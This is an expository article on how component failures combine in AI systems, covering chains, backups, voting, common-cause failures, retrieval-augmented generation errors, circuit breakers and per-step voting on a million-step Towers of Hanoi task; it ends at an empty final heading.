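# Redundancy and dependence among the components of AI systems

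## How component failures combine into system failure

Redundancy means giving a system more components than it needs, so that it can keep working when one fails. Components are dependent when the failure of one changes the probability that another fails. Engineers developed both ideas for hardware, and both now apply to AI systems because an AI application often contains much more than a model. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) lists planners, specialised agents, retrieval systems, memory, tool adapters and points where a human approves an action. Whether the failure of one component ruins the result depends on how the designers arranged the components, whether a person or another component detects the failure, and whether the backup fails on the same inputs.

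A component is any part of a system that can fail separately. A language model produces text, such as an answer or a plan, from the text it receives. A retriever searches a collection of documents and passes on the ones that best match the request. A tool is ordinary software that the model can call, such as a database or a payment service. A verifier accepts or rejects another component's output. An agent is a language model running in a loop, picking an action, reading the result and picking the next action.

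A component fails on a request when it returns a wrong output or none at all. Its reliability is the share of requests on which it succeeds, and that share depends on what people ask. A retriever that finds the right document for 95% of routine questions may do much worse on unusual ones, so a reliability figure holds only for a given mix of requests. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) calls this mix the operational profile.

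Suppose that an online shop runs an assistant for refunds. A retriever finds the passage of the refund policy that applies, a language model works out what the shop owes the customer, and a tool makes the payment. The retriever succeeds on 95% of requests, the model on 95% and the tool on 98%. (These figures are invented, but they are enough to show all of the arithmetic.)

### When every component must succeed

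The refund assistant is an all-required arrangement, which engineers call a series system: the task succeeds only if each component does. If the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one component does not change the probability that another fails, the reliabilities multiply:

$$R_{\text{system}} = R_1 \times R_2 \times \dots \times R_n$$

For the assistant, this gives 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.884, or 88.4%, which is lower than the reliability of any of its parts. The formula is known as Lusser's product law. According to Høyland and Rausand (1994) in *A brief history of reliability*, the first ten German V-1 missiles all failed despite attempts to provide high-quality parts, and Robert Lusser derived the law when he came in as a consultant. The same formula applies to an agent that takes many steps. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) points out that at 95% per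 step, a ten-step task succeeds only about 60% of the time.

Multiplying the components' success rates gives an exact result, with no assumption of independence, if each rate is measured only on requests where all the earlier components succeeded. The model's 95% should therefore be its success rate on requests where it received the right passage. A test that also includes requests where retrieval had already failed counts the retriever's mistakes as the model's. The difference can be large. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), an analysis of 150 incidents in systems with several AI components, estimates that retrieval failures increase downstream generation errors by a factor of 2.3.

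*Odds Law* (2026) gives limits on how much dependence can change a chain's reliability when the component figures are unconditional. A chain that needs every component to work can be no more reliable than its weakest component, and no less reliable than one minus the sum of the failure rates. For the refund assistant, these limits are 95% and 88%. Assuming independence gives 88.4%, which is near the bottom of that range, so a designer who wrongly assumes independence in a chain like this one will at worst overestimate its reliability by less than half a percentage point.

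Treating every component as required is also an assumption. A model that receives the wrong passage from the retriever may still answer correctly from what it learned in training, in which case the retriever's error does no harm on that request.

### Backups, votes and cut sets

In a backup arrangement, or parallel system, one working member is enough, provided that the system uses that member's result. The group fails only when all its members fail, so with independent failures it is the failure rates that multiply:

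$$R_{\text{group}} = 1 - (1-R_1)(1-R_2)\cdots(1-R_n)$$

If the refund assistant gets a second retriever that succeeds on 90% of requests, both retrievers fail on 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of requests. Retrieval then succeeds on 99.5% of requests, and the assistant's reliability rises from 88.4% to 0.995 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 92.6%. This mediocre backup removes nine tenths of the retrieval failures. A better one could add little, since even flawless retrieval would leave the assistant's reliability at 93.1%, the product of the model's and the tool's success rates.

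A majority vote asks for more than a backup arrangement does. With three members, two must be right. Either all three succeed, with probability R³, or exactly two do, with probability 3R²(1 − R), and the sum is

$$R_{\text{2 of 3}} = 3R^2 - 2R^3$$

Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, derived the reliability of a majority vote among three computer modules, assuming that the modules fail independently. Under the same assumption, three models that are each 95% accurate would be 99.3% accurate by majority vote. Voting makes no difference when each model is 50% accurate, and it lowers accuracy below that point, so three models at 40% would give 35%. Voting is therefore better applied to small components that are already reliable. Lyons and Vanderkulk consider a computer with a 37% chance of surviving its mission. Triplicating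 the whole machine would lower that chance to about 31%, whereas dividing the machine into 60 modules and triplicating each one would raise the chance to 95%, if the voting circuits are perfect.

Their modules output a 0 or a 1, so two wrong modules always agree. Two language models can be wrong in different ways, which may leave no majority. The formula counts every such case as a failure, which is cautious if the system can handle a three-way disagreement sensibly, such as by asking a person.

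For systems that mix these arrangements, engineers look for the minimal cut sets. The refund assistant is like a road that splits into two lanes, with one retriever on each, then merges into a single lane that passes through the model and then the tool. A failed component blocks its lane. A cut set is any group of components whose combined failure closes every route, and it is minimal if repairing any one of them would reopen a route. The assistant's minimal cut sets are the model alone, the tool alone, and the two retrievers together. The model and the first retriever also form a cut set, but not a minimal one, because the model's failure is enough to close the road.

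Adding the probabilities of the minimal cut sets gives a quick upper limit on the probability of system failure. Here the sum is 5% + 2% + 0.5% = 7.5%, and the exact figure is 7.4%. The cut sets also show where another backup would help. Once the second retriever is added, the model accounts for most of the remaining failure probability. Three models could then vote on the answer, but all three would read the same retrieved passage. Tunctürk and colleagues note that copies of the last agent cannot mask an error they all receive from the same earlier stage.

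### What a backup needs in order to work

The 92.6% rests on three conditions that the formula leaves out. Something must notice that the first retriever failed. Something must then switch to the second one, or choose its result. And the second retriever must succeed on that particular request. Written out, with *d* for the probability that the system notices the failure and switches, and *r* for the backup's success rate on the requests that the first component got wrong,

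$$R_{\text{group}} = R_1 + (1 - R_1)\, d\, r$$

The independent formula is the special case in which *d* is 1 and *r* equals the backup's overall reliability, and neither condition is safe to assume. A backup that succeeds on 90% of all requests may succeed on far fewer of the requests the first retriever failed on, because those are likely to include the hard ones.

A check can also do harm by rejecting good work. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* describes a verification loop by four rates: how often it catches a true error, how often it then fixes the error, how often it raises a false alarm on a correct step, and how often it then breaks that step. The loop helps only if it fixes more errors than it breaks correct steps. For the two retrievers, a fix means that the backup succeeds (90%) after the first retriever has failed, and a breakage means that the backup fails (10%) on a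 request that the first retriever had handled correctly. If the check catches half of the true failures, it repairs 2.25 requests in a hundred, and it does net harm if it raises false alarms on more than about 24% of the good retrievals. This limit is high because the backup is usually right; with a backup that is right half the time, it falls to under 3%.

The switch can fail too. If it sits idle until the first component fails, its own failure only makes the backup unavailable. A router or vote counter that handles every request is a required component, so its reliability is multiplied with those of the others. If a router between the two retrievers loses 1% of requests, the assistant's success rate drops from 92.6% to 91.7%.

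John von Neumann worked through this problem in lectures that he gave in 1952 and published in 1956. A system that delivers its result through one final element can be no more reliable than that element, as von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, observed. He then supposed that a majority element malfunctions with probability ε and that each of its three inputs is independently wrong with probability η. The output is then wrong with probability

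$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3)$$

The second term shrinks quickly as the inputs improve, but the first stays the same. With inputs that are wrong 5% of the time, a perfect voter has an error rate of 0.7%, and a voter that malfunctions 1% of the time has an error rate of 1.7%. Von Neumann showed that when such elements feed into one another through many layers, the error settles at a low level only if the malfunction rate ε is under one sixth. Above that, the output becomes no better than a coin toss. Lyons and Vanderkulk likewise treat the voting circuit as in series with the module it drives. A vote counter that merges language models' answers sets the same kind of minimum error rate.

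### Loud and silent failures

How often a system detects a failure depends mostly on what the failure looks like. A loud failure produces a signal, such as an error code or a timeout, and a few lines of code can then call the backup. A silent failure is a wrong output that looks normal, so the system doesn't switch to the backup.

In one incident that Paul and Nandy describe, a scheduled job rebuilt a retriever's index (the stored numerical representation of the documents) with a new embedding model. The component that encodes users' questions kept using the old model, so the encoded questions no longer matched the index. The average similarity score between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the retriever still returned its usual number of documents and the language model still wrote fluent answers from irrelevant text. No one investigated for nine days, until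 a user complained. Of their 150 incidents, 51% involved silent degradation of this sort. People took 4.2 days on average to detect a silent failure, compared with 12 minutes for a crash.

These figures deserve some caution because 97 of the incidents come from public reports on open-source projects and 53 from a few unnamed companies. The sample also includes only incidents with a documented root cause, so it misses silent failures that nobody found, and their true share is probably higher. If the refund assistant noticed only half of its retrieval failures, retrieval would succeed on 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 97.25% of requests and the whole assistant on 90.5%. The backup would then give only half the benefit it gives when every failure is noticed.

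Checks between components can detect some silent failures. Paul and Nandy built a test system of six components, injected faults into it, and placed checks between the parts. One check required the average similarity of the retrieved documents to exceed 0.62, which would have caught the mismatched index. Together the checks caught 73% of silent degradation, though this result comes from only that one system.

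Tools raise a further difficulty because a tool's response can differ from what the tool has done. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) separates the response from the state of the world after the call, and notes that earlier work assumed the response accurately described that state. If the payment tool reports success without having paid, the failure is silent. If it pays and then times out, the loud failure misleads the assistant into trying again, and the customer gets two refunds. The paper's remedy is to look up the actual state before retrying.

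Voting among three members can correct an error without anyone noticing which member is wrong, because the two correct answers outvote the wrong one. This works for silent errors as well as obvious ones, as long as the other members do not make the same error.

### Dependence hurts backups and helps chains

Take two components that each succeed on 95% of requests, and vary only how far their failures overlap.

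| | Independent failures | Partly overlapping | Completely overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 0.25% | 3% | 5% |
| Exactly one fails | 9.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Neither fails (an all-required pair succeeds) | 90.25% | 93% | 95% |
| At least one succeeds (a backup pair succeeds) | 99.75% | 97% | 95% |

Each component fails on 5 requests in 100 in every column. When the failures fall on the same requests, fewer requests are affected in total. This helps a chain, which needs both components to succeed, because a second failure on the same request does no further harm. A backup pair loses a request only when both components fail, which happens twelve times as often in the middle column as in the first. The reliabilities in the last two rows always add up to 190%, so positive dependence raises the chain's reliability by exactly as much as it lowers the backup pair's.

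Dependence lowers the chain's failure rate by just over a quarter, from 9.75% to 7%, but raises the backup pair's twelvefold, from 0.25% to 3%. Assuming independence is therefore fairly harmless for chains but dangerous for backups.

If all three members of a majority vote fail on the same requests, the vote succeeds on 95% of requests, no better than a single member. Other patterns of failure can make the vote worse than a single member. Suppose that failures always come in pairs, with each of the three possible pairs failing together on 2.5% of requests. Each member still fails on 5% of requests, but the majority is wrong on 7.5%, so the vote succeeds on only 92.5%.

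### Splitting failures into a shared and an independent part

Failures often overlap because of an identifiable common cause, which is one event or flaw that makes several components fail on the same request, such as a data centre outage or an out-of-date shared index. Components with no part in common can also fail together because some requests are hard for all of them. The beta-factor model is the standard simple way to include overlap in the calculation. It divides each component's failures into those that affect every component in the group at once and those that occur independently. The common-cause share is the fraction of a component's failures that are shared.

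Let the two retrievers fail with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, and let the shared part have probability $q_c$. Then both fail with probability

$$q_c + (1-q_c)\cdot\frac{q_1-q_c}{1-q_c}\cdot\frac{q_2-q_c}{1-q_c}$$

The first term is the common cause. The rest is the chance that the common cause stays away and both retrievers fail for reasons of their own. (The fractions rescale each retriever's remaining failures, so that its total failure rate stays what it was.)

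Suppose that the refund assistant's retrievers use different search methods but read the same index, and that stale entries in it make both fail on the same 3% of requests. Those requests make up 60% of the failures of the first retriever, which fails on 5% of requests, and 30% of the failures of the second, which fails on 10%. The formula gives a joint failure rate of 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0206 × 0.0722 = 3.14%, six times the 0.5% expected if the failures were independent. The assistant's reliability is then 0.9686 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 90.2%, so the backup adds 1.7 percentage points instead of the 4.2 expected under independence. Better monitoring would not prevent the failures caused by stale entries, because the backup reads the same entries. Adding more retrievers on that index would not prevent them either, and even an unlimited number could raise the assistant's reliability only to 90.3%.

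This ceiling is general. In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper on engineered systems, Jones (2025) states that no amount of redundancy can reduce the probability of total failure below that of the common cause. He puts common causes at typically a tenth of all failures and concludes that more than two or three identical units usually add little. Beta-factor arithmetic supports this conclusion. If each unit fails on 5% of requests and a tenth of those failures have a common cause, two units fail together on 0.70% of requests, three on 0.51% and four on 0.50%.

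Some proposals for AI systems still assume that components have no share of their errors in common. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes having several agents do the same step and taking the majority answer. It gives an error rate of 0.116% for five agents with an error rate of 5% each, which is better than a single agent with an error rate of 1%. That figure is correct if the errors are independent. If one tenth of each agent's errors are shared, as in Jones's figure, the rate becomes 0.59%, five times as high. If one fifth are shared, the shared errors alone come to 1%, and the five agents are no better than the single one. The share could well be higher still for agents that run on the same model with the same prompt.

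The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause makes either every member fail or none. It therefore can't represent a flaw that makes only two of three members fail, the pattern that made the vote worse than one member. When components differ in quality, one also has to decide whose failures the share refers to. Tunctürk and colleagues, who apply the model to language-model agents, define it as a fraction of the strongest agent's failures and try a range of values rather than claiming to know the right one.

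Jones recommends lowering the share by using different technologies and manufacturers and by avoiding shared control, power and location. For the refund assistant, that would mean a second index that a separate job builds from the source documents. The retrievers' separate scores are not enough to determine whether this worked. With success rates of 95% and 90%, the share of requests on which both fail (the co-failure rate) could be anywhere from 0% to 5%. Measuring it requires running both retrievers on the same requests and counting the ones that both get wrong.

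## A question-answering system with a retriever, a model and tools

Many question-answering systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a retriever finds passages relevant to a question and a language model writes the answer from them. The facts the model learned in training act as an unintended backup for the retriever, so the system tolerates failures better than a strict chain, where every component must work. How much better depends on what people ask and on what the retriever returns when it misses the relevant passages.

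### From the question to the answer

In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline like those companies use and sorted its errors into 16 types, according to the stage that caused them. One of their test questions was which of two defendants, H. Price or G. Torres, received the longer prison sentence.

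Before the system takes any questions, software cuts the documents into short passages, called chunks, and computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, for each chunk. The retriever computes an embedding of the question and returns the chunks with the most similar embeddings. A second model, the reranker, compares each of these chunks with the question more carefully and passes only the most relevant to the generator, which uses them to write the answer.

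The retriever returned the chunk that gives Price's eight-year sentence, but the reranker ranked that chunk too low to pass on. The generator received only Torres's four-year sentence and answered that Torres had the longer one. An evaluation of the retriever alone would have counted this question as a success.

Errors can also start before retrieval. Another of Leung and colleagues' questions was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The chunk with the answer referred only to "the country", because splitting the document had separated it from the sentence naming the Philippines, and the retriever gave it a low score. Sometimes the answer never reaches the index. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) cut documents into chunks of 80 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and discarded very short leftovers.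 This removed the answers to 23 of 500 test questions, compared with three when the chunks were 140 tokens long.

In many systems the generator can also call tools. For example, it may query a database for a current figure before finishing the answer. If the answer needs that figure, the tool is another required component.

### The model's memory as a backup

Suppose that the retriever and reranker together deliver the right passage for 85% of questions, and that the model answers 90% of those correctly. In a strict chain the system would be right on 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5% of questions, because every missing passage would mean a wrong answer. Counting the questions that the model gets right anyway gives

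$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{found})\,P(\text{correct}\mid\text{found}) + P(\text{not found})\,P(\text{correct}\mid\text{not found})$$

If the model answers 30% of the questions correctly from memory when the passage is missing, total accuracy is 0.765 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 81%. Using the model's memory as a backup requires no router, since the same model reads the passages. But the model has to ignore passages that don't answer the question, and it often fails to.

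In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question. When the context was insufficient, the leading models of that time were still right 35–62% of the time. Memory explains only part of this, because some correct answers remained after the researchers removed the questions that a model could answer without any documents. An incomplete passage must therefore sometimes help.

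Models vary a lot in how well they answer questions from memory. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, a 2026 paper, reports that without retrieval, GPT-4o correctly answered 74 of 100 sampled questions and LLaMA-3.1 answered 49.

*From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) describes a staff chatbot that correctly explains what GDPR stands for, although its retriever missed the section that defines the term. The same fault would ruin an answer about the company's own procedures, which the model never saw in training. For such questions, the last term of the formula is close to zero, and the system is back at 76.5%. A team that tests with general-knowledge questions will therefore overestimate how well the model can make up for retrieval failures.

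Answering from memory also produces silent failures. In the example, a model that always answers is wrong on 19% of questions, while a model that declines whenever the passage is missing is wrong on 8.5% and declines on 15%. Answering from memory therefore adds 4.5 percentage points of correct answers and 10.5 points of wrong answers that look normal. That may be a good trade for a trivia app, but it's a poor one for a system that reports drug doses.

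Joren and colleagues found that large models often answered wrongly when they should have declined to answer. They then added a small model that decides when the system should answer, based on the main model's confidence and on whether the context is sufficient. Among the questions the system answered, this raised the share answered correctly by 2–10%. Under their definition of sufficiency, though, a document containing a wrong answer still counts as sufficient.

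### Documents that disable the backup

A system's instructions can stop the model from answering from memory. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was told to answer only from the retrieved context. When given three true but off-topic passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model named the San Francisco 49ers when it had no documents, but replied that it lacked information when the retriever had failed to find the relevant passage. Overall, it was about six percentage points more accurate with no documents than with ordinary retrieval, though the comparison is rough because the two conditions needed different instructions. Declining is the right behaviour for an organisation that wants every answer to rest on its documents, and it makes the retriever's failure visible.

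Misleading passages are worse, because the model answers anyway. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) built 959 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct passage and two misleading ones. A question might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. One misleading passage truthfully gives the figure for 2016, and the other falsely gives that figure for 2015, so both support the same wrong option. The researchers tested six open-weight models, each on questions it had answered correctly without a passage. The true passage about the wrong year led the models to the wrong option in 29.3% of cases, and the false passage did so in 75.4%.

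At these rates, the model in the example would be a much weaker backup for the retriever. If every miss returned a true passage about the wrong year, place or person, the model would be right on at most 0.30 × 0.707 = 21% of the misses, and the system on 79.7% of all questions. If every miss returned a false passage, the figures would be 7% and 77.6%, the latter barely above the figure for the strict chain. The real numbers would be lower, because models that avoid the planted answer sometimes decline or choose another wrong option. Passages of the first kind deserve particular attention because a retriever that misses still returns whatever text is most similar to the question.

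Warning the model that documents may be misleading gives only limited protection. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of one set of questions correctly without documents but only 42.0% with misleading ones, even though the instructions told it to treat the documents sceptically. When Wang and colleagues asked their models whether the passage about the wrong year, place or person applied to the question, the models recognised the mismatch only 62.4% of the time. Even on questions where they recognised the mismatch, they chose the planted answer 20.3% of the time when they had only that passage. An instruction to use only applicable passages roughly halved the errors, but mainly because the models declined to answer far more often, and it lowered accuracy even when the correct passage was present.

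*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested three small models on misleading passages. Of their answers, 59.6% repeated the answer planted in the passage and only 4.3% were correct. The 4.3% is weak evidence about how often the passages overrode the models' memory, because the comparison figure, 53–73% correct, comes from tests where the models had the right passage. It doesn't show how many questions they could have answered from memory.

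Stronger models may resist misleading passages better. *IRB* (2026) finds that frontier models with the right information in memory generally keep to it when retrieval goes wrong, and that reasoning models make fewer errors then. The six models in *MisleadQA* were much smaller, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the researchers switched off the reasoning mode of the three that offered one. *IRB* also counts retrieval as correct only when the top five passages include every document needed, so a failed retrieval there need not contain anything that supports a specific wrong answer, as every misleading passage in *MisleadQA* does. The 29% and 75% figures are probably too pessimistic for a leading model facing ordinary retrieval misses, but they are a reason to measure the backup on the passages that a system's own retriever returns when it fails.

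### Why retrieving more can lower answer quality

Retrieving more passages per question raises P(found), but it can lower P(correct | found), because the model has to pick the right passage out of a longer text. In the example, raising P(found) from 85% to 90% would not improve overall accuracy if the model's accuracy with the right passage fell from 90% to 86.7%.

Muthyam measured both effects on 500 questions, averaging over several chunk sizes. F1 measures the word overlap between the answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

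| Passages retrieved | Source document found | Answer text in the prompt | Average prompt length (tokens) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 242 | 0.510 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 341 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 425 | 0.474 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 470 | 0.426 |

With five passages instead of three, the prompt contained the answer more often, but the share of exactly correct answers fell from 48.1% to 36.7%. If nearly all the correct answers came from prompts that contained the answer, the model's success rate on those prompts fell from about 64% to 46%.

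This result does not establish a general law of distraction. The generator was FLAN-T5-base, a small and old model, and the software cut off every prompt at 512 tokens. Muthyam names this cut-off as a possible cause. It is a likely one, because with five passages F1 was 0.242 for chunks of 120 tokens but 0.524 for chunks of 140, and distraction alone can hardly explain that gap. The prompt put the question after the passages, so the cut-off may sometimes have removed part of the question.

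In *MisleadQA*, irrelevant text did little harm once the correct passage was also present. Models shown only a true passage about the wrong year, place or person gave the planted answer 29.3% of the time, and adding the correct passage cut this to 0.9%. When the correct passage was paired with a false one, the rate was still 21.0%. It was 38.1% when the false passage came first and 3.9% when the correct passage came first. These tests used only two passages at a time, far fewer than many systems retrieve, but they suggest that for newer models the main danger of retrieving more passages is picking up one that contradicts the correct passage.

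### Finding the stage that failed

Naveed and colleagues ran 300 questions through each of five open-source pipelines, for a total of 1,500 runs. Two language models, given the reference answers, judged whether each stage had introduced a fault, and a third settled their disagreements. The pipelines gave 357 wrong answers, and in 252 of those runs (71%) at least one stage before the generator was faulty. The paper also describes these answers as caused by an earlier stage, which slightly overstates what the labels show, because the generator can also make a mistake in the same run. The judges agreed on 94% of stage decisions, but no one checked the test labels against independent human judgments.

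Of the 551 runs with at least one faulty stage, 202 still ended in a correct answer. To see which faults matter most, the researchers deliberately introduced faults while the pipelines were running. In 150 runs, they cut the query in half or misspelled its key name before the system computed its embedding. Only 19 of those runs gave a wrong answer; most of the others avoided one because the retriever could still find the right passage.

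By contrast, removing the evidence usually led to wrong answers. The judges confirmed a retriever fault in 50 runs where the researchers had withheld the relevant chunks, and 49 of those answers were wrong. For the reranker, 26 of 29 answers were wrong. The model therefore answered correctly from memory in at most one of the 50 runs with a retriever fault, compared with 30% in the worked example. This may be partly because one of the three question sets uses artificially generated documents, whose contents a model is unlikely to have learned in training.

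Hidden faults matter because they surface when someone asks a question the backup can't answer. RAGLog, a tool by Naveed and colleagues, looks for them by checking each stage's inputs and outputs, and it doesn't need a reference answer. It identified a faulty stage in 144 of the 202 runs where the final answer was right. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent running on the same underlying model, did so in 59. RAGLog also raised a false alarm on 13.6% of the faultless runs.

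Faults are harder to trace when an agent searches several times and each search builds on the last. *When Failures Propagate* (Pothuru, Setty and Vidra, 2026) gives the example of a question about the president of the country that set up a truth commission with Satyo Husodo's country of birth. The agent first finds that Husodo was born in Indonesia, then that the other country is East Timor, and then who its president is. Nominally, all three steps are required.

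The researchers took questions that an agent had answered correctly, corrupted the result of one search and let the agent continue. In one set of tests, they gave Claude Haiku 4.5 no documents, irrelevant documents, a false claim or outdated information at one of three steps. It still answered correctly in 82–84% of cases, whichever step they corrupted. The steps are partly redundant because a later search can find what an earlier one missed.

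Subtler faults were harder to recover from. When the researchers changed a single fact in an otherwise relevant document, two agents recovered in 71% of cases if the fault came at the first search, 70% at the second and 27% at the third. A fault near the end leaves fewer chances to search again. The 27% figure comes from only 48 cases on one set of questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

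Recovery was easier because the document collection never contained the false fact. If it had, later searches could have returned the same error. The model could also have produced a correct final answer from memory, and the recovery rate doesn't separate those answers from ones corrected by later searches.

When the agent did fail, finding the original fault was difficult. In the Indonesia example, the researchers replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the results of the second search. The agent finally reported that the president's name was not available, and a language model acting as judge identified the third search as the source of the error. In the first set of tests, the judge had the correct answer but identified the corrupted search in 26%, 25% and 43% of failures at the three steps, which is about as good as picking one of the three searches at random.

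### Slow tools, circuit breakers and quality gates

Failures can also spread between requests. The 150 incidents that Paul and Nandy collected fall into five groups, according to where each failure began.

| Origin | Incidents | Most frequent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 (25.3%) | An outdated or mismatched index |
| Generation | 31 (20.7%) | Invented content when the retrieved text is poor |
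| Tools | 29 (19.3%) | A slow tool holding up everything behind it |
| Orchestration (the software that passes work between components) | 28 (18.7%) | Endless retries or loops |
| Integration (the conversion of data between components) | 24 (16.0%) | Values that change type on the way |

Retrieval accounts for only a quarter of these incidents. This doesn't contradict the 71% in Naveed and colleagues' study, because the collection counts each incident once, however many wrong answers it causes, and many incidents are stalls or crashes rather than wrong answers. The collection also leaves out most outages at cloud providers.

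A slow tool can cause failures in requests that don't need it. The orchestrating software keeps each unfinished request in memory while it waits for the tool, and waiting requests build up until little capacity remains for anything else. In eight of the ten timeout incidents, one slow tool cut the number of requests the whole system could handle by 60–80% within minutes. Retrying can make things worse. In one incident, a tool returned a malformed reply and the software kept repeating the call, running up $2,400 in charges over a weekend.

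A circuit breaker is software that stops calls to a failing component. Paul and Nandy's version stops them after five failures within 30 seconds. For the next 30 seconds, components that depend on the failed one immediately receive a prepared fallback response instead of waiting. Paul and Nandy tested the breaker and a second protection, which gives each component its own share of memory and connections, on their six-component test system. They used 23 faults, one for each kind of failure in their collection, and ran each fault 100 times with and without each protection. The breaker reduced the average number of components that a failure reached from 3.8 to 0.4. The second protection reduced the proportion of simultaneous requests affected from 78% to 28%.

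With three or more protections, recovery took 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes with basic monitoring alone. Paul and Nandy concede that this is a weak baseline, because many teams already retry failed calls after increasingly long pauses. They also tested only one system, outside live use, and on the same kinds of failure that they had designed the protections for. The mechanism is sound, but the benefit could be much smaller in another system.

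A breaker that counts error codes won't open for a silent failure, so Paul and Nandy recommend that it also track measures of quality, such as the relevance of the retrieved text. Their quality gates, which are checks between components, work on the same principle and caught most silent degradation in the same test system. The similarity check after the retriever catches a mismatched index, but it would probably pass a passage about the minimum wage in the wrong year, which is almost as similar to the question as the passage for the right year.

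The gate after the generator checks whether the answer agrees with the retrieved text, and accounts for most of the 120 milliseconds that the gates typically add to a request. If a model does the checking, it may make the same errors as the generator. Even a perfect check would approve an answer copied from the wrong document. It could also reject a correct answer that the model gave from memory, which would remove the model's memory as a backup on the questions where retrieval had failed.

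## A million-step task with a vote at every step

Another way to protect a chain is to carry out each step several times and vote on the result. Long chains need this protection because even small error rates add up. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, completes a task that requires 1,000 correct steps only 37% of the time. To have a 90% chance of completing a million steps, it would need to make only about one error per ten million steps.

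### One call for each move

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that completed a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of that length. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and 20 disks need 1,048,575. When earlier researchers asked a single model to write out the whole sequence, it usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but its success rate then dropped to zero as the number of disks increased.

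MAKER makes separate calls to the model for every move. Each call includes the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model replies with the move and the resulting position, which MAKER passes on to the next step. The prompt doesn't include reasoning from earlier calls, so it stays short, and the error rate per move hardly changed as the researchers added disks.

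For each move, MAKER collects several replies and counts matching ones as votes for the same answer. It accepts an answer once that answer has *k* more votes than any other. Before counting, it discards replies that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such replies often contained confused reasoning.

To choose a model, the researchers measured error rates on a random sample of moves and estimated the cost of a 95% chance of success. These are four of the options in the cost table of *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*:

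| Model | Errors per move | Lead needed (*k*) | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.58% | 6 | $1,700 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.39% | 12 | $71,200 |

MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini. The open model gpt-oss-20B looked cheaper, but OpenAI's service was more reliable than the one hosting gpt-oss-20B, which matters when a task needs over three million calls. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

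### How a small lead removes most errors

Suppose each vote is right with probability *p* and all wrong votes go to the same answer. This is the worst case, because wrong votes scattered over several answers are less likely to win.

Take any series of votes that the right answer wins. It contains *k* more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and every wrong vote for a right one, gives a series that the wrong answer wins. The swapped series is less likely by a factor of $(p/(1-p))^k$. Every winning series has exactly one such counterpart, so this factor is also the odds in favour of the right answer. One of the two answers must eventually win, which gives

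$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

A task with *s* steps succeeds only if the right answer wins every vote, so its probability of success is this expression raised to the power *s*. For the 1,048,575 moves of the puzzle and a model that is right 99% of the time, the results are:

| Lead needed (*k*) | Chance of a wrong decision on one move | Expected wrong decisions | Chance of a perfect run |
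|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

If each call has a 1% chance of error, the run will probably fail with a required lead of three votes but almost certainly succeed with a lead of four, which takes about a third more calls. Each extra vote in the lead allows a task about 99 times as long with the same chance of success, so the lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the task's length. At gpt-4.1-mini's lower measured error rate, the formula gives a 98.9% chance of a perfect run with a lead of three and less than 1% with a lead of two.

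An ordinary majority vote among three replies would do much worse than a lead of three, although it uses almost as many calls. At 99% accuracy, it would make about 312 wrong decisions over the whole puzzle. This is because it accepts a two-to-one vote, whereas MAKER keeps sampling replies until one answer leads by three.

The method depends on small steps. If one call had to make 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only about one call in 23,000 would get them all right, so MAKER would need an enormous number of calls to find even two matching correct replies.

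### Moves that the model keeps getting wrong

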